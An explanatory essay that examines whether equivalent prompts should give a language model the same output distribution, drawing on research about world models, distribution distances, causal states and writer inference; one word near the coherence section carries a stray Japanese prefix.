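# Should equivalent prompts give a language model the same output distribution, and what would that show about world models?

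## Prompts, output distributions, equivalence and world models

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Two users can have the same intent, meaning they want the same thing from the model, but word their prompts differently. One might type "What's the capital of France?" and the other "Which city is France's capital?" Should the model then give each possible reply the same probability for both prompts?

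*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) uses this pair of questions as its example and answers yes. It connects this answer to the idea of a world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change, on which the model's outputs depend. On this view, a model that represents what the user wants should give the same output distribution however the user phrases the request. The opposing view is that phrasing is evidence a good predictor should use. A middle view is that only the content of the replies has to match. Comparing these views requires specifying what the probabilities are assigned to, when two prompts count as equivalent, and which of several meanings of "world model" is intended.

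### From tokens to whole responses

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in the text the model computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, and from that vector it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters $\theta$ so that the tokens that really came next in a huge collection of texts $D$ get high probability. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, state the objective in terms of log-probabilities. It amounts to making this loss as small as possible, on average over the texts in $D$:

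$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $n$ is the length of a text, $x_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ are the tokens before that one. The two France questions are simply two different runs of earlier tokens. No term in the formula rewards the model for treating them alike, so if it does treat them alike, that has to come from regularities in the texts or from later training.

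The probability of a whole response $s$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the response and $s_{<i}$ is the response tokens before it. If a reply opens with "The" with probability 0.3, and "capital is Paris" then follows with certainty, the full reply has probability 0.3. The output distribution gives the probability of every possible response. There are too many possible responses to list, because their number grows exponentially with length, so researchers estimate the distribution by sampling. A program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the reply ends. Each reply is a single draw, so one reply to each of two wordings cannot prove that the distributions match or that they differ. Kunievsky and Evans collected 25 replies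 to each prompt in their experiments.

Sampling has a setting called temperature, $T$, which changes the token probabilities before the program draws a token. Each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so $T = 1$ leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely token, until near zero the program picks that token every time. Higher values flatten the distribution.

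The meaning of the probabilities also depends on the kind of model. A base model has had only the next-token training above. Given "What's the capital of France?", it may well continue with another quiz question, since text of that sort often goes on that way. An instruction-tuned assistant has been trained further. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the usual sequence as next-token prediction followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Typically, developers fine-tune on example requests with good replies, then reinforce replies that human raters or automatic checks score well. A probability of 0.7 on "Paris" is a base model's estimate of how such a text continues, but for an assistant it is closer to a disposition to answer "Paris". It makes more sense to demand equal distributions from assistants, because an assistant's reply is meant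 to serve a request, whereas a base model's continuation is meant to resemble what people write. The five models Kunievsky and Evans evaluated are all instruction-tuned.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Take an invented model with only two possible replies to the France questions.

| Response | "What's the capital of France?" | "Which city is France's capital?" |
|---|---|---|
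| "Paris" | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Either reply (the answer is Paris) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |P(s) - Q(s)|$$

Here TV is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no response in common. If a fair coin decides which of the two prompts the model receives, and an observer sees the reply, the observer's best guess about which prompt was used is right with probability ½(1 + TV). That probability is 65% here, and would be 50% if the distributions were identical.

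Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, takes responses drawn from $P$ and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each one is under $P$ than under $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

With natural logarithms, KL in the France example is about 0.184 from the first wording to the second and about 0.192 in the other direction, so it is not symmetric. It is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to a response that $P$ can produce. KL is practical to use because the logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum. If the model's token probabilities are available, one can sample replies to one prompt, score the same token sequences under the other prompt, and average the differences in log probability.

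Both calculations compare exact wordings, which is a comparison at the string level. At the answer level one first groups together the responses that say the same thing and adds up their probabilities. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a meaning $c$ this way:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Both France questions give Paris a probability of 1, so the total variation at the answer level is 0. Grouping never increases total variation, but it does not always reduce it. If the second wording had produced "The capital is Lyon" with probability 0.6, the total variation would have been 0.6 both before and after grouping.

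Kuhn and colleagues used the grouping for a different purpose, to measure how uncertain a model is. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) later developed it into a detector for arbitrary false answers. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues that also applies here, a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives an entropy (a standard measure of spread) of 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33. To decide which strings shared a meaning, Kuhn and colleagues used a second, smaller model, which judged whether each answer implied the other in the context of the question. It agreed with their manual labels on 92.7% of cases in one question set and 95.5% in another, so measuring at the answer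 level introduces an error that measuring at the string level does not.

A worse problem with string-level distances is that they also change with reply length and temperature, which are not what people mean by consistency. Suppose a longer reply contains ten independent choices of style, each with the probabilities in the table. KL is then ten times as large, about 1.84, and total variation rises to about 0.68, although no single choice differs more than before. In the France example, the two replies diverge at the first token, so total variation falls to about 0.15 at $T = 2$ and rises to about 0.54 at $T = 0.5$. Near zero temperature it reaches 1, because each wording then produces its own most likely reply every time. The answer-level distance is 0 in all of these cases.

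Rephrasing a prompt can change the substance of a model's answer as well as its style. Kunievsky and Evans asked Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, how many hours a month a mid-sized city's social planning department spends on coordinating events. Some phrasings drew estimates of around 40 hours and others 60 to 80, while for others the model put much of its probability above 100. Grouping synonymous answers doesn't remove these differences, because the estimates themselves differ.

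### Kinds of equivalence

Two prompts are equivalent if they express the same request under a stated standard of sameness. Five standards are in common use, and they set quite different requirements for a model.

The France prompts are paraphrases of each other, with the same content in the same language but different words. Competent speakers can recognise paraphrases like these without knowing any geography. Even so, exact paraphrases are hard to produce in bulk. Two human annotators checked 200 machine-made rewordings for Kunievsky and Evans. One judged that 95% preserved the original intent, and the other 91%. Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore be a response to small but real changes in the request.

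Translating a prompt keeps its content and changes its language, as in "Quelle est la capitale de la France ?" A French speaker presumably wants a reply in French, so it would be a fault for a model to give the same probabilities over strings for both the French and English prompts. It makes sense to compare them only at the level of answers. Kunievsky and Evans use translation to paraphrase English prompts rather than as a test, passing each prompt through two other languages and back into English.

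Two statements are logically equivalent when they must be true or false together. "Is every swan in the park white?" and "Is it true that no swan in the park is any colour but white?" must get the same answer, but seeing this takes an inference, and for other pairs the inference can be arbitrarily hard. Any two mathematical theorems are true in every possible case, so strictly they are equivalent, even though someone who asks about one isn't asking about the other. Kuhn and colleagues test whether each sentence implies the other, which is in principle a test of logical equivalence. In practice, a small classifier applies the test to short answers and mostly detects paraphrase.

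Two prompts can also be equivalent because they use different names for the same thing. "How old was Mark Twain when he died?" and "How old was Samuel Clemens when he died?" have the same answer because both names refer to one person, a fact that can't be derived from grammar or logic. A model that lacks this fact has no way to treat the questions alike, however well it handles language. Swapping the names can also change the answer, as it does in "Is Mark Twain a pen name?" and "Is Samuel Clemens a pen name?" It is easy to include prompts that are equivalent only because of such a fact in a collection of paraphrases without noticing. For example, Kunievsky and Evans treat a traveller's request for a faster way to Terminal B and a request for the way to the gate for flight 718 as having the same intent. That is true only if flight 718 leaves from Terminal B, which isn't stated in the second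 request.

Finally, two histories can lead to the same state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. Only the number of discs in each column limits the next move. A game that opens with column 1 and then column 2 reaches the same state as one that opens with column 2 and then column 1, so the same continuations are legal. The two records are equivalent only in what can happen next. They describe different pasts, so a question about the first move would have a different answer for each. The column counts are a latent state, an unobserved fact that the prompt implies but does not state. Kunievsky and Evans apply the idea to ordinary requests by treating the user's intent as the latent state and the prompt as evidence of it.

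### Three senses of "world model"

The idea of a world model predates the field of AI. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Researchers have never agreed on the details. Zhu calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", and Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, finds no single accepted definition. She borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that runs from a look-up table of memorised answers, through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the moving planets), to a full simulator. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow.

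Researchers who study the insides of networks usually use "world model" to mean something like the map, a representation of the current state that is decodable from the network's activations. In the talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas discusses whether networks trained to generate text build representations of its meaning, and perhaps of the world it describes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the most exact definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. Under their definition, a middle layer of a network contains a world model if a simple function, often a linear one, recovers from the layer's activations a simplified description of whatever produced the input. Their example is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron's activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

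Two restrictions keep this definition from being trivial. The decoding function must be simple, because a powerful enough decoder could compute the description itself. And no equally simple function must be able to recover the same description from the raw input. The second restriction excludes more than one might expect, because a linear function can recover a rough picture of geography and social structure just from counts of which words occur together. Li and colleagues do not require the network to predict the effects of actions.

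In reinforcement learning, control and robotics, that prediction is the whole point. A world model there is a model of how states change: given the state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$, it yields the next state or a probability distribution over next states,

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats this transition rule as the core of the concept, while noting that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images are and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task. Alaswad and colleagues contrast the transition rule with the next-token objective. They grant that language models represent some facts about entities and space, but point out that nothing in the objective forces those representations to update consistently. What the formalism implies about equivalent prompts depends largely on how one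 defines a state. *From Tokens to States* (2026) fits every language model into the formalism by defining the state as the token sequence and the transition as appending a token. This is formally correct, but it makes the two France questions different states, so nothing would follow about how a model should treat them.

The remaining sense concerns only outputs. Vafa and colleagues count a model as having recovered the world behind its training data if, after every history leading to any state, it can generate all the continuations possible from that state and no others. They show that checking one next move at a time is a poor test of this, because a program that picks one of the seven Connect-4 columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states when the grid has 1,000 rows. They therefore test whether the model permits the same set of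 longer continuations after histories that end in the same state, and different sets after histories that end in different states. Kunievsky and Evans also use only outputs, but they require equal probabilities, whereas Vafa and colleagues require only the same set of permitted continuations. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can extract an approximate transition rule from the choices of any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals.

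A system can have a world model in one sense and lack one in another. Li and colleagues note that a look-up table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly, which would pass a test on outputs, but they think it unhelpful to say that the table models the game. The reverse happened when Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from Manhattan taxi rides. The networks' internal states appeared to encode the current location, and nearly all of their next turns were legal, but the street map implied by their outputs looked little like Manhattan's. Giving equal answers to equivalent prompts is therefore part of having a world model if the term means a pattern in outputs, but at most evidence of one if it means something inside the network.

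## The argument that equivalent prompts should give equal distributions

A navigation app works out a car's position from satellite signals and plans a route from that position. If two different sets of signals put the car at the same corner, the app plans the same route, because the signals affect the route only through the position. The argument for equal distributions is that a prompt should likewise affect a language model's output only through the user's intent, so prompts that express the same intent should give the same distribution. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) make this comparison in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, noting that a model in vision or navigation has to infer the hidden variables that govern its surroundings instead of reacting to pixels.

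### From a shared state to a shared distribution

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response and $s$ a latent state, such as what the user wants. The laws of probability always allow this expansion:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid s, x)$$

The factor $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to state $s$ given the prompt. The factor $P(y \mid s, x)$ is the probability of the response given the state and the exact prompt. The argument then assumes that once the state is known, the prompt's wording has no further effect on the probability of the response.

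$$P(y \mid s, x) = P(y \mid s)$$

Statisticians and philosophers describe this by saying that the state "screens off" the wording. Substituting it into the expansion gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid s)$$

and the prompt now appears only in $P(s \mid x)$. If two prompts $x$ and $x'$ give every state the same probability, the two sums agree term by term, so $P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x')$ for every response $y$. Equivalent prompts must have equal output distributions.

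"Conveying the same state" has to mean giving the same probabilities over states, and prompts from users with the same intent don't always do that. Suppose some users want a one-word answer and others want an explanation, and a model gives one word to 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Suppose also that the model assigns probability 0.8 to the user wanting one word when the prompt is "Capital of France?", and 0.5 when it is "Could you tell me what the capital of France is?" It will then give one word 76% of the time for the short prompt and 55% for the long one. The outputs differ even though the premise holds perfectly, because the long prompt leaves more doubt about the intent. The total variation between the outputs can't exceed the total variation between the probabilities over states (0.21 against 0.3 here), so prompts that are nearly equivalent as evidence must get nearly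 equal output distributions.

The argument depends on the screening-off premise, because every other step is arithmetic. The premise is trivially true if the state includes the prompt's wording, but then it doesn't show that paraphrases should give equal distributions. For example, the hidden states that a network computes from a prompt automatically screen off the prompt, because the prompt affects the response only through them, but two paraphrases generally produce different hidden states. The substantive claim is that something much coarser, like an intent or a position on a map, screens off the wording. A model that copies its user's spelling violates this claim, because "colour" in the question makes "colour" more likely in the reply even given the user's intent.

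Kunievsky and Evans base their argument for equal distributions on what is in the training data. People's tone and word choice vary with their personality, mood and social norms, so human text contains many accidental correlations between how someone writes and what comes next. A model can learn these correlations and change its answer when only the style has changed. They compare the problem to causal inference, where a researcher has to separate the effect of one variable from the effects of others that vary with it. In the 2026 version of their paper, they also argue from fairness. Phrasing often varies with dialect or education, so a model whose answers depend on phrasing can systematically disadvantage some groups. If a model gave worse medical advice when questions were badly spelled, few people would accept the same pattern in the training texts as a justification.

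### Consistency and sensitivity

Kunievsky and Evans write $\tau(p)$ for the intent that prompt $p$ really expresses and $\pi(\cdot \mid p)$ for the model's output distribution. Under their Definition 2.1, a language model has a world model if both of these conditions hold for every pair of prompts $p_i$ and $p_j$:

$$\text{Consistency: if } \tau(p_i) = \tau(p_j), \text{ then } \pi(\cdot \mid p_i) = \pi(\cdot \mid p_j)$$

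$$\text{Sensitivity: if } \tau(p_i) \neq \tau(p_j), \text{ then } \pi(\cdot \mid p_i) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid p_j)$$

The derivation above supports consistency, at least for prompts that leave no doubt about the intent. It doesn't support sensitivity, which Kunievsky and Evans have to add separately. Without sensitivity, a model that replies "I can't help with that" to every prompt would pass, because it gives all prompts the same distribution. Sensitivity alone isn't enough either. A program that repeats each prompt word for word is sensitive, because it gives prompts with different intents different distributions, but it isn't consistent, because it does the same to paraphrases. A model that meets both conditions gives two prompts the same distribution exactly when they have the same intent.

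The constant model is also a risk in reinforcement learning, where researchers often train a network to compress observations into simpler states. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that a network trained only to make each compressed state predict the next one can map every observation to 0. Its prediction that the next state will be 0 is then always right.

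Taken literally, consistency is much harder to satisfy than sensitivity. A difference in the ninth decimal place is enough to break consistency and to satisfy sensitivity. A real network computes slightly different numbers for almost any two inputs, so it will tend to fail consistency and pass sensitivity regardless of what it represents. Kunievsky and Evans avoid this problem in their experiments by measuring how much of the variation in answers comes from intent and how much from phrasing.

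It is also hard to say when two prompts share an intent. Kunievsky and Evans discuss a prompt that asks whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and another that asks whether a number drawn from between −1 and 1 is positive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. They say these prompts have the same intent despite their different subjects, because both users want a 50/50 split between "1" and "0". They also say that two prompts share an intent if they reliably elicit the same output distribution from the model. Read strictly, this criterion makes sensitivity true of every model, including the constant model, because "same distribution, therefore same intent" is the contrapositive of the sensitivity condition. To exclude the constant model, someone has to decide which prompts share an intent before looking at the model's outputs, which is the purpose of $\tau$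 in the definition.

The 2026 version of the paper keeps the two conditions but calls the property "intent comprehension". That name seems better, because the property concerns only outputs.

### States as groups of histories

The underlying idea, that two pasts count as the same state if they leave open the same future, is much older than language models. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a basic theorem about it in 1957 for formal languages, which are sets of permitted strings. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever ending one adds to both, either both results are permitted or neither is. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a machine with finitely many states can recognise a language exactly when the strings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class.

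A machine with three states, one per remainder, can check whether a binary number of any length is divisible by 3. Appending a digit $b$ to a number $n$ gives $2n + b$, so the new remainder depends only on the old remainder and $b$. The strings 10 and 101 (two and five) both leave remainder 2, so any ending that makes one divisible by 3 does the same for the other. The strings 1 and 10 leave different remainders, and appending 1 gives 11 (three), which is divisible by 3, and 101 (five), which is not. The smallest machine must merge strings with the same permitted endings and separate the rest, and these two requirements correspond to the two halves of Definition 2.1. The Connect-4 test by Vafa and colleagues has the same form, since it compares the continuations a model permits after different histories.

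An ending is either permitted or not, but a language model assigns each ending a probability. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the probabilistic version, called computational mechanics, in 1989. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) defines a causal state as a group of histories with the same probability distribution over futures. For example, a random sequence might follow every 0 with a 1 and be equally likely to produce either digit after a 1. The sequence has infinitely many possible pasts but only two causal states, because only the last digit affects the probabilities of what follows. A predictor needs to store about 0.92 bits on average (the entropy of the two states) to predict as well as if it stored the whole past.

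In this theory, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove, rather than assume, that the causal state screens off the past from the future, meaning that the two are independent given the state. Each past determines its causal state, and all pasts in the same state have, by definition, the same distribution over futures, so learning which of them occurred adds no information about the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that no other grouping of pasts predicts equally well with less memory.

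This does not prove the premise about intent, though. The theorem guarantees screening off for the groups that Shalizi and Crutchfield derive from the distributions, whereas Kunievsky and Evans start from users' intents and require prompts with the same intent to have the same distribution. The derived groups need not match users' intents, and for human text they probably don't. In an example of the argument that wording is evidence, a writer who has typed "colour" is more likely to type "favourite" later, so two spellings of one question can belong to different causal states.

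Computational mechanics establishes that if the true distribution over futures is the same after two histories, any accurate predictor gives them equal distributions, no matter how it works inside. This is a strong reason to expect consistency from a good model in Connect-4 without further strategy, or in a world where position alone determines what can happen next.

Reinforcement learning has a version for decisions. Here the standard notion is bisimulation. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states are bisimilar when every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups of next states with the same probabilities:

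$$r(s,a) = r(s',a), \qquad \sum_{u \in C} P(u \mid s,a) = \sum_{u \in C} P(u \mid s',a)$$

for every action $a$ and every group $C$ of bisimilar states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) has a homely example with dishes in a room. For a washing-up robot, a bisimulation could take account of where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper. Phrasing, on the view under discussion, is wallpaper.

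However, bisimulation only allows an agent to ignore irrelevant differences between states; it doesn't require it to. A robot that starts with the plates in a blue room and the cups in a green one loses nothing if both orders are equally good. Likewise, an assistant loses nothing by answering "Paris" to one wording and "The capital is Paris" to another if the user is equally happy with both. States can also be grouped more loosely. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy in which bisimulation is the finest grouping and the coarsest puts states together whenever they have the same best action. Anyone who argues for equal distributions has to say which of these standards they are relying on.

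Which histories count as the same state also depends on what one is trying to predict. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting what an agent will observe given its actions, predicting how it will act given its observations, and predicting the whole interaction between agent and environment. In the paper's example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, the other leaves it alone, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. An agent that could leave the bit alone indefinitely might arrive at infinitely many degrees of belief about it, so the environment has infinitely many causal states. But if the agent never leaves the bit alone for more than two steps before resetting it, only finitely many of those beliefs arise, and a finite model describes the whole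 interaction.

Baltieri and colleagues point out that a state sufficient for predicting observations need not be sufficient for predicting the agent's own actions. A language model's reply is an action, so by the same reasoning, two prompts could put the model in the same state regarding France but in different states regarding how it will phrase its answer.

### Meaning as a distribution over continuations

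The criterion can also be used to define what a prompt means for a given model. In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2024), Liu, Trager and colleagues propose representing a prompt by the scores a model gives to all of the prompt's possible continuations. Two prompts with identical scores then have the same meaning for that model. Liu and colleagues note the connection with the smallest machine in automata theory.

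Their score for a continuation $t$ of $m$ tokens is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which reduces the effect of length. To compare prompts $u$ and $v$ they sample continuations from both and average the difference in log score:

$$d(u,v) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \bigl|\log M(t \mid u) - \log M(t \mid v)\bigr|$$

In one example, "The man used a sword to slice a plastic bottle" and "A man sliced a plastic bottle with a sword" produce similar scores, while sentences about a flute player and a barking dog produce different ones. Twenty continuations per sentence, each at most 20 tokens long, were enough for the experiments.

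Liu and colleagues then compared these distances with human ratings of how similar two sentences are, on seven sets of sentence pairs. With Falcon-7B, an open base model, the rank correlation averaged 65.7, where 100 is perfect agreement. Using only the model's distribution for the next token gave 22.4, partly because a word like "The" is a likely next token after almost anything. The averages rose with model size, from 49.3 for the small GPT-2 to 66.6 for LLaMA-33B.

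So the way a model continues a text reflects much of what people take the text to mean, even though Liu and colleagues didn't train the models to judge similarity. This is decent support for the idea behind the criterion, but weaker support for the criterion itself. A rank correlation measures whether pairs of sentences that are closer in meaning get smaller distances, and it could be perfect even if every pair of paraphrases had a distance well above zero. The sentences were also mostly statements for a base model to continue, whereas the criterion is usually applied to requests to an assistant.

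A forum post, *Alignment from equivariance II*, applies a similar idea to moral questions. It suggests asking a model "should I do X?" in English, having the model translate the question into German, and checking whether it tends to answer "ja" to the German version when it answers "yes" to the English one. According to the post, frequent agreement would be a good argument that the model means something independent of the words it uses. The post reports no experiment, and the test depends on the model translating the question correctly.

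### The argument from belief

A different route to the criterion starts from what a belief is about. Someone who is 70% confident that Paris is the capital of France has a belief about France, and France doesn't change when someone rephrases the question. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, build this into a formal account of a model's confidence. They start with a set $\Omega$ of ways the world might be and a probability measure $P$ over it. Write $[x]$ for the class of all questions equivalent to $x$, and $[y]$ for the class of all answers equivalent to $y$. In each possible world $\omega$, the question has a correct answer $A_{[x]}(\omega)$. The model's confidence in an answer is then

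$$c([x],[y]) = P\bigl(A_{[x]} = [y]\bigr)$$

Since $c$ takes classes as inputs, paraphrases automatically get equal confidence. Matta and colleagues present this as an ideal to test models against and don't assume that any model has such beliefs.

The case for equal distributions draws on two classical arguments. Richard Cox showed in 1946 that, under certain consistency requirements, any system of degrees of belief must behave like probabilities. The older Dutch book argument, from Frank Ramsey in 1926, treats degrees of belief as betting prices. For example, a contract might pay $1 if the capital of France is Paris. An agent with confidence 0.7 under one wording and 0.4 under another would pay a bookmaker 70 cents for the contract when he describes it in the first wording, and sell him the same contract for 40 cents when he describes it in the second. The two payouts cancel whatever the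 capital is, so the agent is certain to lose 30 cents.

An agent whose confidence in an answer differs between equivalent wordings of a question has in effect put two prices on the same bet, and for factual questions this looks like a plain mistake. The argument is less useful for output distributions, because it concerns confidence in answers and so doesn't apply to differences in the exact strings a model produces. Confidence in an answer is also distinct from the probability of giving it. An agent who is 70% sure the answer is Paris and wants to be right as often as possible should answer "Paris" every time. To get from beliefs to sampled answers, Matta and colleagues have to assume explicitly that the model gives each answer with a probability equal to its confidence in that answer. They note that much research on sampled answers relies on this assumption without stating it.

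Their main experiments used an open reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They sampled 16 replies to each question, had a language model group the replies by meaning, and used each group's share of the replies as the model's confidence in that answer. On paraphrased factual questions from the ParaRel collection, confidence in the top answer differed by 0.163 on average between two phrasings. When they instead asked the model to state its confidence, or to judge an answer true or false, the difference was only 0.025. But these two methods gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, so confidence varied little between any two questions, equivalent or not, as it would with the constant model.

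Matta and colleagues also tested questions that are logically related without being paraphrases. An example of such a pair is "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" and "What is the capital of France?" Anyone who can answer the first by working through both steps can answer the second, so confidence should never be higher for the first than for the second. On these two-step questions, the model's confidence was higher for the harder question in 31% of cases.

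The figure of 0.163 needs careful reading because, with only 16 replies per phrasing, chance alone produces large differences. If a model gave its favourite answer with probability 0.7 under both phrasings, two samples of 16 would still differ by about 0.13 on average. Matta and colleagues attribute the result to sampling each prompt independently. But they also report that in six models the spread between phrasings grew from 0.438 to 0.508 when they went from 4 replies to 16. This is evidence against a pure chance explanation, since chance differences should shrink with more replies. The measure can also miss real differences, because it compares only the level of confidence in the favourite answer. A model that is 80% sure of Paris under one phrasing and 80% sure of Lyon under another gets a perfect score.

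They also tested nine other models, with spreads between 0.252 and 0.677. Asking LLaMA-3-8B to think step by step reduced its spread only slightly, from 0.498 to 0.488. Within the LLaMA family, the spread rose with size, from 0.252 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.625 for the 70-billion-parameter one, yet the paper elsewhere describes smaller models as more sensitive. It also gives the ParaRel sample as 1,500 facts in the main text and 35 in the appendix. It is reasonable to conclude that these models' confidence changes with phrasing, but these inconsistencies make it unwise to rely on the exact amounts or on any trend with size.

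### Coherence and truth

None of these arguments requires the model to be right, because Definition 2.1 compares the model's outputs only with each other. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020. Asked about the economy of 2023, it might give the same outdated answer to every phrasing of the question. Although the answer would be wrong, they would take its stability as a sign that the model had formed a coherent and unified picture of the economy described in its data.

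Adding the sensitivity condition still doesn't require the model's answers to be true. A model that always placed the French government in Rome and the Italian one in Paris could satisfy both conditions perfectly. Conversely, a model that always names the right capital still fails if its wording of the answer depends on how the question is phrased.

チェックing a model's coherence can reveal errors but can't show that its probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.7 of being the capital of France under one phrasing and 0.4 under an exact paraphrase. If these numbers are supposed to be its confidence given the same evidence, at least one of them is wrong. A tester can find this out without knowing the capital of France, so the check is useful for questions whose answers nobody knows yet. If both numbers are 0.7, the tester learns nothing about whether 0.7 is right.

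## The argument that wording is evidence and should change the output

A model that gives Paris a probability of 0.7 under one phrasing of a question and 0.4 under another has made a mistake only if the two phrasings are the same evidence about what comes next. According to the opposing view, they usually aren't, because people who word the same question differently also tend to write different things afterward. On this view, a model trained to predict text should use the wording, since ignoring it would make its predictions worse.

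### A mixture over writers

Take two wordings of one question: "Paracetamol dose for a febrile four-year-old?" and "How much paracetamol can you give a four-year-old with a fever?" Both ask for the same thing, but the clipped version sounds like a clinician. Let $w$ be the kind of writer, $x$ the prompt and $y$ what comes next in the text. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\, P(y \mid w, x)$$

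Suppose the clinical phrasing comes from a clinician with probability 0.8 and the everyday phrasing with probability 0.2. Clinicians continue with a dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) with probability 0.7, and lay writers with probability 0.1, whichever phrasing they used. These numbers are invented, but they fix the correct predictions:

$$\text{clinical: } 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58 \qquad \text{everyday: } 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.22$$

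A predictor that has to treat the phrasings alike does best by predicting the average, which is 0.40 if both are equally common. Its extra loss is the KL divergence from the correct prediction to 0.40, which is 0.066 nats for the clinical phrasing and 0.073 for the everyday one, or about 0.07 on average (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Even the correct predictions lose 0.60 nats on average, because nobody can be sure what a given writer will do. Ignoring the wording therefore raises the loss by more than a tenth.

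The same holds for any set of phrasings that share an intent. If a model must make the same prediction for all of them, its lowest achievable average loss rises by the mutual information between phrasing and continuation, a measure of how much each tells you about the other. The increase is zero only when the two are independent, so next-token training pushes a model away from consistency whenever the phrasing helps predict what follows.

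This argument is consistent with the derivation of equal distributions from a shared latent state. If the state includes what kind of writer produced the prompt, the two phrasings give different probabilities over states, and the derivation no longer implies equal output distributions. So the disagreement is about whether the state should include the writer.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models do something like this sum. Andreas claims that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers an approximate, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's likely author, and that this representation affects what the model generates. To show how this could happen, he invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe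 everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and doesn't state that author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network to predict them.

Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the original. A linear function could recover the kind of author from the network's hidden state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

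This network as a whole has no consistent opinion about anything in its toy world, and Andreas thinks we should expect this. If people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training texts, a belief belongs only to the author the model is currently simulating. When an answer changes with the prompt, the model may be accurately switching from one author to another.

The encyclopedia example doesn't quite establish the point about phrasing, because its authors differ in what they assert but have no style, so the network can only identify them by content. Andreas also describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% after an introduction attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% after a passage of conspiracy theories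 and pseudoscience. Neither text contained any information about the questions, so the difference came from who seemed to be answering. But an introduction naming Professor Smith is a much stronger clue than a choice between two paraphrases. *DAIQ* (2025) is closer to the case of paraphrases. It reports that models infer a writer's demographic attributes from the question alone, and warns that people may be getting personalised answers without being told.

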